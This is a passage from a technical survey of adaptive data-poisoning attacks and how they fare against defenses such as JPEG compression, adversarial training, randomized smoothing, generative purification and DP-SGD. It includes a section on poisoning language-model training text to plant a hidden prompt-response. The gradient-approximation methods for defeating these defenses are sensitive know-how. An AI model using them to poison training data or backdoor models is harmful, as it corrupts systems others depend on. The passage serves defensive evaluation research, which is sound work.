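$$\mathrm{round}(z)+\big(z-\mathrm{round}(z)\big)^3,\qquad\text{with slope } 3\big(z-\mathrm{round}(z)\big)^2.$$

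At $z=1.7$ the polynomial's slope is 0.27. The slope rises to 0.75 near a rounding threshold and falls to 0 at a whole number. The polynomial therefore concentrates the attacker's changes on patterns close to a threshold, while the straight-through slope weights all patterns equally. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) reports that Shin and Song's approximation greatly weakened JPEG as a defense at test time.

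If the attacker also uses a smooth version of JPEG in the forward pass, its output should be close to that of real JPEG. In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) improved on the best earlier version by 3.47 decibels on average, which corresponds to cutting the squared pixel error to less than half. At strong compression, the gain was as much as 9.51 decibels, which corresponds to cutting the error to about a ninth. They also report strong adversarial attacks with their version, so its derivatives seem useful too.

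Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values directly. With two bits per color channel, only the values 0, 85, 170 and 255 remain. If an attacker can change each value by at most 16, only the 96 of 256 possible values that lie within 16 of a rounding threshold can be made to round differently. For those values, the attack can shift the rounded result by 85, more than five times the attacker's limit. The attacker again needs a straight-through gradient estimate or a smooth approximation of the rounding function to find which pixels to change.

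### Poisons made to survive compression

Compression works very well against poisons that weren't made to withstand it. When Chen and colleagues applied JPEG to a training set poisoned with their strongest attack, the attack's success rate fell from 90.13% to 0.07%. Bit-depth reduction lowered it to 2.48%. The victim's accuracy on clean images fell from 91.99% to 83.60% with JPEG and to 89.28% with bit-depth reduction. These poisons had gone through differentiable crops and flips but not through compression, so the test shows only that robustness to one kind of augmentation doesn't carry over to another.

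*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined how JPEG compression removes a poison. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. The poison's pixel changes clustered around two values before compression, but followed a single bell-shaped distribution, like random error, after compression at quality 25. Compression also made the frequencies in the generator's internal representation of the images more like those of clean images.

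In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) showed that simple compression counters 12 kinds of unlearnable examples. They also considered adaptive poisons and concluded that these are not an ideal way to overcome compression. This leaves open whether compression inherently limits how effective poisons can be or whether stronger ones had yet to be found.

Later results favor the second possibility. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds unlearnable examples using only linear classifiers, without differentiating through JPEG, and reports strong robustness on CIFAR-10 at JPEG quality settings from 90 down to 10. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports test accuracy close to random guessing on ImageNet across a wide range of JPEG qualities, even when the victim also removes high frequencies. Both results indicate that some perturbations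 can survive JPEG, though neither explains why the 2023 adaptive poisons fell short.

Differentiating through JPEG can help too. In *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), compression raised the accuracy of models trained on four kinds of poisoned data by an average of 38%. Including a differentiable JPEG at quality 75 in the optimization made the paper's own poison much more robust. Quality 75 is fairly mild compression, so this doesn't show whether the method works when compression is strong.

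*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses the straight-through estimator to protect photographs from DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning an image generator on pictures of a particular person. According to the paper, the estimator lets the optimizer move the perturbation into low and middle frequencies, which survive compression. The straight-through slope is the same for every frequency, so any preference for those frequencies must come from the forward pass, where the attacker evaluates the model on the compressed image.

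Nearly all of this evidence concerns data owners who perturb every image, and the effect can depend on perturbing all of them. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests with adversarial training, accuracy was 30.69% when all the images carried the noise but 82.98% when 20% of them were clean. A targeted attacker with a 1% budget has to change one prediction even though most of the training data supports the original one. The success of recent unlearnable examples therefore doesn't show how far such an attacker could raise the 0.07% that Chen and colleagues measured under JPEG.

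## Adversarial training, purification and discrete inputs

Data augmentation changes training images at random, whereas adversarial training and purification compute a specific change for each image. Adversarial training does this by solving a small optimization problem in every training step, and purification does it by passing the data through a generative model. An attacker has to differentiate through that computation or choose which parts of it to leave out. Text and graphs pose a different problem because the attacker can only change whole words or connections.

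### Victims who poison their own batches

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to poisoning. Their victim attacks its own data at every training step:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and stand-in targets. In the main experiments, each image had a 75% chance of being poisoned.
2. Pick a false label for the targets, namely the most common label among the images to be poisoned.
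3. Run five steps of gradient matching to find perturbations that would push the current model toward the false label.
4. Train on the whole batch with the correct labels.

A real gradient-matching attacker takes about 250 steps but has to use a surrogate, whereas this victim attacks the exact model it is training.

On CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% over 20 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took 16 times as long.

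Geiping and colleagues adapted the attack by training the surrogate with the same defense and settings as the victim. They also tried simulating the defense while optimizing the poisons, but this weakened the attack, which they attributed to gradient masking. Simulating random crops had made the attack much stronger, but a crop leaves most of the poison intact. The perturbations in this defense can be as large as the poison and depend on which images share the batch. The attack may have weakened because the gradient was noisy or incomplete, so the result doesn't show that no poison can work against the defense.

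Other results depend less on the attacker's ability to predict a long training run. In one transfer-learning test, the victim retrained only the last layer of a defended model, and the attacker knew that exact model. The attack, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target with poisoned images in the model's feature space. It succeeded every time without the defense, 90% of the time when the victim poisoned a quarter of each batch, 70% at half and 10% at three quarters.

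In a backdoor test, the attacker pasted a fixed 4-by-4-pixel patch into 5% of the training images without optimizing anything. The backdoor worked 70% of the time with a checkerboard patch and 80% with a logo. Both rates fell to 26% when the victim pasted pieces of other images into its own batches. Because this attack uses no gradient, part of the protection can't be due to a bad attack gradient. The defender can also fail to solve an inner optimization problem. When the victim tried to optimize the worst possible patch instead of pasting image pieces, the rates were still 63% and 80%, and training took six hours instead of 17 minutes.

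### When the inner perturbation can stay fixed

Differentiating through the victim's inner optimization takes a lot of memory, so attackers often compute the perturbation $\delta^*$ and then treat it as a constant. Danskin's theorem justifies this in some cases. Suppose the victim trains on the worst-case loss

$$\phi(\theta,x)=\max_{\delta\in S} f(\theta,x,\delta).$$

If $f$ is smooth, $S$ is closed and bounded, and only one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

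$$\nabla_x\phi(\theta,x)=\nabla_x f(\theta,x,\delta)\big|_{\delta=\delta^*},$$

and the same holds for $\theta$. A small change in $x$ also moves $\delta^*$, but at a maximum this movement has no first-order effect on the loss. This is enough for the robust unlearnable examples in the previous section, because Fu and colleagues needed only the slope of the worst-case loss.

A poison gradient usually requires more. The poison acts through the victim's training gradient $\nabla_\theta\phi$, so the attacker has to differentiate a second time:

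$$\frac{d}{dx}\nabla_\theta\phi=\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}+\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}\,\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial x}.$$

Holding $\delta^*$ fixed drops the second term, which Danskin's theorem does not make zero. For example, let $f=\theta x\delta-\delta^2/2$ with scalar $\theta$, $x$ and $\delta$. The maximum is at $\delta^*=\theta x$, so the victim's training gradient is $\theta x^2$. At $\theta=x=1$, the derivative of this gradient with respect to $x$ is 2, but an attacker who holds $\delta^*$ fixed gets 1.

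The second term vanishes when small changes in $x$ do not change $\delta^*$. This can happen when the victim may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount and the worst perturbation pushes every pixel to its limit. The approximation then fails only where a pixel switches from one limit to the other. The same condition applies to small changes in $\theta$, which affect the derivatives $J_k$ in an unrolled run.

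If the victim solves the inner problem poorly, freezing the perturbation can make even the first derivative wrong. Suppose the victim in the example starts at $\delta=0$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.1, stopping at $\delta=0.1\,\theta x$. The loss it reaches is $0.095\,\theta^2x^2$, whose slope in $x$ is 0.19 at $\theta=x=1$. Freezing the perturbation gives a slope of 0.10, because it ignores how $\delta$ changes with $x$, and changing $\delta$ can still raise the loss at this point. An attacker can instead differentiate through the victim's steps, which is practical when there are only a few.

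In an earlier workshop version of their work, Geiping and colleagues showed that their defense reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the inner objective is the negative of the training loss. If the inner objective is gradient matching instead, the victim chooses $\delta$ for one objective and trains on another, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply to the training loss, even if the victim solves the inner problem perfectly.

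### Poisoning models trained for certified robustness

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the model picks the top class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change to the image shorter than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This guarantee covers changes to test images, but it says nothing about changes to the training data. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, created poisons that shrink the average radius for one class.

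In practice, the victim estimates $p_A$ by counting votes. A small change in the model's parameters usually leaves every vote the same, so the estimated radius has zero derivative. Mehra and colleagues replaced each vote with the model's softmax probability, using an inverse temperature to control how closely the probabilities approach hard votes.

Suppose there are two classes, $\sigma=0.25$, and the correct class gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three noisy copies of an input. Counting votes gives $p_A=0.67$ and a certified radius of 0.108, while averaging the probabilities gives $p_A=0.63$ and a "soft" radius of 0.085. If the last probability drops to 0.35, the vote count doesn't change, but the soft radius falls to 0.074, which gives the attacker a usable gradient. The attacker uses the soft radius only to optimize the poisons and measures success with the standard certification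 procedure.

Mehra and colleagues used implicit differentiation for the inner loop and solved the resulting linear system approximately. They restarted the simulated victim from new random parameters after every few updates to the poisons, to keep the poisons from overfitting to one run. They report that this kept the poisons effective when victims trained from scratch.

The poisoning attack altered every training image in the target class by at most 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of the class's test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius above zero. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 ships at $\sigma=0.25$, averaged over five victim models.

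| Victim's training method | Certified accuracy, clean → poisoned | Average radius, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise augmentation | 85.8% → 26.8% | 0.521 → 0.059 |
| MACER (maximizes the certified radius) | 83.8% → 72.4% | 0.593 → 0.379 |
| SmoothAdv (adversarial training of the smoothed model) | 78.8% → 55.8% | 0.504 → 0.271 |

Poisons optimized for a victim with ordinary training cut that victim's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but lowered the noise-augmented victim's accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because they measure the unsmoothed model's accuracy rather than certified accuracy. Even so, someone who ran only the unadapted attack would have concluded that training with noise nearly eliminates the threat.

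The smaller losses for MACER and SmoothAdv may partly reflect approximations in the attack. Against SmoothAdv, the attacker computed adversarial examples in two steps, held them fixed while updating the simulated victim, and recomputed them after each update to the poisons. This ignores how $\delta^*$ changes. Against MACER, the attacker used two noisy copies per image, while the real victim used sixteen. Mehra and colleagues found that poisons made for plain noise augmentation transferred very well to the other two methods, so a surrogate that is easier to optimize may give the attacker a better gradient than one that matches the victim's training method but is poorly optimized.

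They also checked the optimizer on a toy problem with a known answer. The theory predicted that the best poison would shrink the average radius to 0.355, and the numerical attack shrank it to between 0.354 and 0.359, depending on the noise level.

### Purifying the training data

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, clean the whole dataset with a generative purifier once before training. One version learns an energy function $G$ that is low for natural images and repeats a noisy downhill step,

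$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\gamma\,\nabla G(x_k)+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\xi_k,$$

typically 150 times. The other uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it, in about 75 steps.

An attacker can add the purifier $\Psi$ to the gradient-matching objective by replacing $F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta)$ with $F(\Psi(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta)$. The usual BPDA attack treats the purifier as the identity on the backward pass. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* explains that this ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient. Since purification happens before training and doesn't depend on the victim's parameters, the resulting error affects only the poison's direct contribution to each training step.

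That error can still be large. For a fixed noise draw, one energy step multiplies a small perturbation by $I-\gamma\nabla^2G$. Suppose $\gamma$ times the curvature is 0.02 in one direction and 0 in another. After 150 steps, the purifier shrinks a perturbation in the first direction to about 5% of its size ($0.98^{150}$) and leaves one in the second unchanged. If the attacker's loss at the purifier's output has slope 1 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, the identity approximation puts most of the poison in the first direction. A small poison chosen this way has only 53% of the effect of one of the same length that follows the exact gradient.

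Bhat and colleagues took their poisons and attack settings from earlier work, so their tests measure how well PureGen removes poisons that were not designed to survive it. The energy version lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 44% to 1% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.0%. The diffusion version lowered the success rate to 0% and accuracy to 90.9%. JPEG compression, a much simpler defense, also lowered the success rate to 0%, with 90.0% accuracy. In one transfer-learning test labeled "WhiteBox", the two versions of PureGen lowered attack success from 98% to 6% and 9%, but the label doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker knew about the purifier.

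Stronger poison worked even when it was not adapted to the defense. Narcissus is a backdoor attack that adds a faint pattern to images of one class. When it altered every image in the class by up to 16/255, it succeeded 77.5% of the time against the energy version and 69.4% against the diffusion version.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster purifier with a discrete step. The purifier encodes each CIFAR-10 image as an 8-by-8 grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, and decodes the result into an image. Choosing the nearest vector has zero derivative almost everywhere. The paper calls this step "a hard information bottleneck that attackers cannot bypass" and reports attack success rates of 0% for gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope and 1.64% for Narcissus.

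These are standard attacks, and Branch and colleagues report no adaptive one. The vector-quantized autoencoder underlying their purifier already uses straight-through gradients to train its encoder, so an attacker could use the same substitute for the discrete step. *ECLIPSE* (2024), by contrast, reports that its diffusion purifier withstood an adaptive attack created by the defense's own designers.

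Testing PureGen with the identity approximation would take little computation. Bhat and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 in 923 seconds with the energy model and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion model. An attacker who poisons 1% of the data would have to purify 500 images at each attack step, which would take about 9 or 42 seconds at the same speed. A 250-step attack would therefore need roughly 40 minutes or three hours of purification. Exact gradients would take longer and use more memory, because the attacker would have to differentiate through every purification step.

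### What better gradients did to purifiers at test time

Researchers have studied adaptive attacks on purifiers much more thoroughly at test time than at training time. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compares BPDA with attacks that differentiate through the defense. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack, with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

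| Defense | BPDA | Gradient through the defense |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% |

When a purification process was too long to fit in memory, Lee and Kim differentiated exactly through a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The resulting gradient is still approximate, but unlike the identity approximation, the surrogate preserves much of the purifier's effect on different directions.

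DiffPure's original evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving an additional equation backward instead of storing every step. These gradients are exact in theory, but their accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy under the adjoint attack, compared with 46.8% under Lee and Kim's attack. Another defense, SODEF, kept 57.8% under the adjoint attack, above the undefended model's 53.7%. Direct backpropagation lowered SODEF's accuracy to 49.3%, so the defense had made the model easier to attack.

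Measured accuracy also depends on the attack algorithm. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, but only 46.8% under projected gradient descent (PGD) combined with averaging over random draws. PGD repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns the image to the permitted range. *DiffAttack* (2023) addresses the memory problem by backpropagating through one segment of the process at a time. It also adds a loss on intermediate reconstructions, because gradients from the final classification can vanish or explode.

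In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu attribute much of the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers to incorrect gradients and to tests that purify each attacked image only once. But the random draws made during purification can provide some real protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that attacks averaging over these draws raised the classifier's loss only moderately, while attacks with the randomness removed raised it sharply. An evaluator who fixes the noise therefore gives the attacker information that a real attacker may not have. The same applies to poisoning if the victim purifies the data with secret random seeds.

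The identity approximation remains common. *Stochastic Security* (2020) evaluated a test-time energy-based purifier with BPDA and averaging, and reported 54.9% accuracy under attack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses the identity approximation to evaluate a new purifier, with up to 200 attack steps to compensate for the approximate gradient. Neither averaging nor extra steps correct a consistent error in the gradient's direction.

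Poisoning differs because the attacker needs perturbations that survive purification and then steer a new training run, usually while controlling only a small share of the data. Lee and Kim's results are good evidence that testing PureGen with the identity alone could understate the attack's strength. They don't show whether, or by how much, a better attack would raise the near-zero poison success rate against PureGen.

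### Relaxing the choice of words

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, by a vector called an *embedding*. To optimize a token in the training text, an attacker can keep a score for every token in the vocabulary and convert the scores into Gumbel-Softmax weights $y_v$. The model then receives the weighted average

$$e=\sum_v y_v e_v,$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can use gradient matching on text. During language-model training, each token is also the answer the model should predict from the preceding tokens. If the attacker optimizes tokens that the victim trains the model to predict, the weights therefore enter the loss a second time, as a blended label.

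*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient matching with this relaxation so that dataset owners can detect whether someone trained a language model on their text. The method optimizes inserted text so that its training gradient resembles that of a secret prompt and response, neither of which appears in the training data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to teach the secret to language models trained from scratch. Since these models trained on actual tokens, the result already accounts for any effectiveness lost in converting the relaxed weights back to text.

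Converting a relaxed solution, which blends token embeddings, back to discrete tokens can ruin a poison that had a low loss during optimization. Suppose three tokens have one-number embeddings of −1, 0.4 and 1, and the attacker's loss is $(e-0.1)^2$. A blend of 45% of the first token and 55% of the third has a loss of 0. Choosing the token with the largest weight gives $e=1$ and a loss of 0.81. The middle token would have had a loss of only 0.09, but the blend gives it no weight.

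Lowering the temperature pushes the weights toward a single token, but it can lock in a bad choice early. An attacker can convert the weights to real tokens at regular intervals, recompute the loss and keep the best text found. Trying single-token replacements at the end can recover part of what the conversion loses, as it would in the example. This search requires more evaluations than the randomized rounding of word counts described earlier, because tokens with neighboring IDs may have unrelated meanings. Gradient matching alone doesn't make the text read naturally, so the attacker faces a further constraint if the victim filters out odd text.

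### Relaxing edges in a graph

A graph neural network classifies nodes, such as papers in a citation network, using their own features and those of their neighbors. An attacker can poison it by adding or removing edges before training. Each entry $a_{uv}$ of the graph's adjacency matrix is 1 if an edge connects nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat these entries as real numbers when computing the gradient. They differentiate the attacker's objective through the simulated training run. If the attacker wants to raise that objective, the estimated benefit of flipping an edge is

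$$(1-2a_{uv})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{uv}}.$$

The factor in parentheses is 1 for an edge the attacker could add and −1 for one they could remove. The attack flips the edge with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The graph stays discrete throughout, so the result needs no rounding. Small changes consistently caused large drops in accuracy, and in some cases the poisoned network did worse than a simple classifier that ignored the edges.

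The estimate can still be wrong because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip adds or removes an entire edge. Suppose a node averages the features of its $n$ neighbors, and the attacker connects it to a node whose feature differs from that average by $d$. The estimated change is $d/n$, but the actual change is $d/(n+1)$. With one neighbor, the estimate is twice the actual change, and with nine, it is only about 11% too high. The attack may therefore waste flips on nodes with few neighbors.

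Another approach gives every possible flip a weight between 0 and 1 and updates all the weights together, projecting them so that their sum stays within the budget. At the end, the attacker uses the weights as probabilities to sample several discrete graphs and keeps the most damaging one that fits the budget. This method can revise earlier choices, but rounding the weights to a discrete graph loses some of the attack's apparent effect.

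That loss can be large when each node averages over its neighbors. Suppose 100 nodes have one neighbor each, the attacker can add 10 edges, and each new neighbor's value differs from the existing one's by $d$. Giving every node a new edge of weight 0.1 changes each average by $0.1d/1.1=0.091d$, for a total of $9.1d$. Ten whole edges change ten averages by $0.5d$ each, for a total of $5d$. Rounding therefore removes 45% of the apparent effect, no matter which ten edges the attacker picks. The relaxed optimum spreads its weight thinly because the first fraction of each edge has the most effect.

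In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) designed adaptive attacks for each of seven popular graph defenses, which variously clean the graph, change the network or change its training. They attacked both before and after training. For poisoning, they differentiated through the training run and used both relaxed edges and greedy edge flips.

Most of the defenses were no better, or only slightly better, than an undefended network. Earlier evaluations had made them look much more robust because they almost always used attacks that ignored the defense. One of the worst results was for SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph's matrix with an approximation built from its largest singular values. The standard derivative of this step divides by differences between squared singular values, so it can become unstable when two are nearly equal. An attack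 that only backpropagated through the decomposition could fail for that reason alone, but adaptive attacks reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy far below that of the undefended network.

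## Gradient clipping and noise in DP-SGD

A victim can also limit poisoning by restricting how far any one example can move the model, which doesn't require inspecting or altering the training data. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) does this by shortening long gradients and adding random noise to every update. Its designers wanted to keep trained models from revealing who was in the training data, but the same restrictions apply to poisoned examples.

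Gradient clipping and noise addition both have exact derivatives that an attacker can use, unlike a filter or a rounding step, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The attacker faces a weak signal, high variance, and the heavy computation needed for second derivatives of individual examples.

### The update and its derivative

At each step, DP-SGD draws a random batch $S_t$, computes a separate gradient for every example in it, and shortens any gradient longer than the clipping norm $c$. It then adds noise to the sum:

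$$g_i=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta_t),y_i\big),\qquad \bar g_i=g_i\cdot\min\!\big(1,\,c/\|g_i\|\big),$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_{i\in S_t}\bar g_i+\sigma c\,\xi_t\Big).$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, and $b$ is the average batch size. The derivative of the clipped gradient with respect to the original one is

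$$D_i=\frac{\partial\bar g_i}{\partial g_i}=\begin{cases} I & \text{if }\|g_i\|<c,\\[4pt] \dfrac{c}{\|g_i\|}\Big(I-\dfrac{g_i g_i^\top}{\|g_i\|^2}\Big) & \text{if }\|g_i\|>c.\end{cases}$$

The matrix in parentheses removes the part of a change in $g_i$ that points along $g_i$, and the factor $c/\|g_i\|$ shrinks the rest. The derivative doesn't exist where $\|g_i\|=c$, but the norm almost never equals $c$ exactly in a real training run.

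The two derivatives that enter an unrolled poison gradient are then

$$\frac{\partial\theta_{t+1}}{\partial\Delta_i}=-\frac{\eta}{b}\,D_i\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\Delta_i},\qquad J_t=I-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in S_t}D_iH_i,$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of example $i$'s loss. The noise appears in neither formula, although it changes the parameters at which the attacker evaluates them.

Clipping requires the attacker to compute each example's gradient and the derivative of its norm, whereas the average loss of the batch is enough when every $D_i$ is the identity, as it is without clipping. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so storing separate gradients for a batch of 128 images takes about 5.6 gigabytes at every step. The attacker can recompute them instead, but that takes more time.

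### Clipping a single gradient

Take a model with two parameters, a gradient $g=(3,4)$ and a clipping norm of 1. The gradient has length 5, so the victim uses $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The derivative is

$$D=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

Clipping removes a change along $g$, such as from $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$, and shrinks a small change at right angles to $g$, in the direction $(4,-3)$, to one fifth of its size. The straight-through estimator clips on the forward pass but replaces $D$ with the identity on the backward pass, so it passes both changes in full.

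The straight-through derivative can have the wrong sign. Suppose the attacker wants to increase the first coordinate of the clipped gradient, and brightening one pixel moves $g$ by $(0.3,\,1)$ per unit. The straight-through derivative is 0.3, so the attacker brightens the pixel. But this mostly increases the second coordinate of $g$, and because $g$ is now longer, clipping scales both coordinates down more. The exact derivative is $0.128\times0.3-0.096\times1=-0.058$. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 units moves $g$ from $(3,\,4)$ to $(3.03,\,4.1)$, and the first coordinate of the clipped gradient falls from 0.600 to 0.594.

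The attacker can avoid this error by using the exact $D$, which has a short formula. Once the individual gradient is available, multiplying $D$ by a vector takes one inner product and a rescaling.

### How the error compounds

In an unrolled run, the substitute also changes the derivatives $J_t$. Suppose every gradient in the batch stays five times too long, and an early poison has displaced the parameters at right angles to those gradients, in a direction where the loss has curvature 1. With a step size of 0.1, each later step multiplies the displacement by

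$$1-0.1\times\tfrac15\times1=0.98.$$

The straight-through estimator leaves out the factor of one fifth, which gives 0.90. After 50 steps, 36.4% of the displacement remains, but the straight-through estimate is only 0.5%.

The straight-through estimator makes an error in the opposite direction on the poison's direct effect, because it doesn't shrink that effect to one fifth. The table combines the two errors and shows how much a unit change in the poisoned example's original gradient contributes to the final parameters, omitting the common factor $-\eta/b$.

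| Training steps left after the poison acts | Exact contribution | Straight-through contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.163 | 0.349 |
| 19 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 0.073 | 0.005 |

The straight-through calculation overstates the poison's effect in the last 19 steps and understates it in earlier steps. If the poison acts with equal strength in each of 50 steps, the last ten supply 29% of its total effect and the first ten supply 13%, but the straight-through calculation gives 65% and 1%. An attacker who relies on these figures will design a poison for the nearly finished model and largely ignore the poison's influence on early training.

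The straight-through estimator makes a different error when the displacement is along the gradients. Moving further up the slope makes the gradient longer, but clipping cuts it back to the same length, so the victim's updates are no larger than before and the displacement doesn't shrink. The exact factor is therefore 1, but the estimator again multiplies by 0.90, which wrongly implies that the displacement soon fades.

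Real gradients vary in length and direction from step to step, so the size of the error will too. Gradient matching avoids the compounding because it never multiplies the $J_t$ together.

### What the noise does to the attacker

An attacker can differentiate the whole run exactly for a fixed noise draw, but the victim's draw will be different. Suppose a poison can raise some quantity in the final model by at most 1, the victim's noise shifts the same quantity by a random amount with standard deviation 1, and the attack succeeds if the total increase exceeds 2. The strongest permitted poison then works 16% of the time.

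An attacker who simulates a single run in which the noise is +1.5 will find that a half-strength poison is enough, but that poison works in only 7% of new runs. If the simulated noise is −1.5, no permitted poison succeeds and the attacker may give up. Averaging over many draws fixes both problems, but the noise still limits the success rate to 16%.

The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the number of poisoned examples. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one of its CIFAR-10 models for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096 drawn from 49,500 images, so each image takes part in about 207 steps. If an image's clipped gradient had length $c$ and pointed the same way every time, it would contribute $207c$ in that direction. The accumulated noise in that direction would have a standard deviation of $\sigma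 c\sqrt{2500}=50\sigma c$. With $\sigma=1$, the image's contribution would be about four standard deviations of the noise.

An attacker who controls 1% of the data has 495 such images. If all their gradients were identical, their joint contribution would be 495 times as large as that of one image, while the noise would stay the same. Real gradients differ from each other, and the gradients of clean images counteract them. Still, noise that hides a single example may do little to hide the combined effect of several hundred coordinated ones.

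### The straight-through estimate in gradient matching

The best-known adaptive attack on this kind of training is in an appendix to the 2020 gradient-matching paper by Geiping and colleagues. Their victim clipped at a norm of 1 and added increasing amounts of noise. To save computation, it clipped the whole mini-batch's gradient instead of each example's. The attacker also clipped the poison gradient and added new noise to it each time they evaluated the matching objective. In effect, this is EOT with one draw per evaluation.

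The appendix doesn't specify how the attacker differentiated the clipping. Borgnia and colleagues, who reused the method, called it a straight-through estimate. If that is right, the estimate omits the matrix $D$, and so ignores both the shrinkage and the removal of changes in length. It omits nothing for the noise, because the noise's direct derivative is zero.

The omission may matter less for gradient matching than the examples above suggest, because gradient matching maximizes a cosine, which depends only on direction. If the attacker clips the summed poison gradient and adds no noise, clipping doesn't change the cosine. With $g=(3,4)$, a clipping norm of 1 and a target gradient along $(1,0)$, the exact derivative of the cosine is $(0.128,\,-0.096)$ and the straight-through derivative is $(0.64,\,-0.48)$. Both point the same way, and the factor of five between them hardly matters because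 the attack uses signed updates.

Adding noise after the clip breaks this agreement. The length of the clipped gradient now affects the cosine, since a longer signal stands out more from the noise. An attacker using the straight-through derivative therefore wastes some of its limited pixel changes on lengthening a poison gradient that already points partly the right way, because the victim clips off the extra length.

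When the noise is much larger than the signal, the straight-through and exact directions in parameter space have a cosine similarity of about $\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the poison gradient and the target gradient. If those gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The error can be larger in pixel space, where small changes to the image may affect the poison gradient's length more easily than its direction.

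The attack's other simplifications could therefore matter more. It optimizes the poison at one set of parameters, and the appendix doesn't mention training the surrogate with clipping and noise. Optimizing a noisy objective may also take more steps. Geiping and colleagues found that, even without noise, cutting the attack from 250 steps to 50 lowered its success rate from 91.25% to 40%.

### How much adaptation helped

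Borgnia and colleagues ran this attack against two noise levels, using the same CIFAR-10 setup as in their augmentation tests.

| Noise level | Success, not adapted | Success, adapted | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP-SGD | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

At a noise level of 0.05, the defense looked almost perfect against the unadapted attack. Simulating the clipping and noise raised the success rate to 40%, a gain of about 3.5 standard errors if the averages come from 20 independent runs. The increase from 77% to 86% at the lower noise level is less than one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

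An informed attacker could achieve a success rate of at least 40%, and possibly more with a better optimizer. Part of the remaining drop from 90% may be real protection. The model trains on the same noisy updates that the attack has to work through, and its accuracy on clean images fell by more than ten points. Geiping and colleagues found a similar tradeoff, in which pushing the success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

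These results also make DP-SGD harder to compare with data augmentation. MaxUp limited the adapted attack against it to 20% with higher accuracy, but that attack adapted only the surrogate, while the DP-SGD attacker simulated the defense on the poison. Stronger attacks on augmentation could narrow or reverse the difference.

### Do these settings guarantee privacy?

Take any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set of possible trained models. Let $p$ be the probability that training on the first dataset gives a model in that set, and $q$ the same probability for the second dataset. The training procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if it always satisfies

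$$p\le e^{\varepsilon}q+\delta.$$

In this subsection, $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter, not the limit on pixel changes. A small $\varepsilon$ means one example barely changes the probabilities. Apart from the small allowance $\delta$, one example can multiply them by at most 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and by at most almost 3,000 at $\varepsilon=8$.

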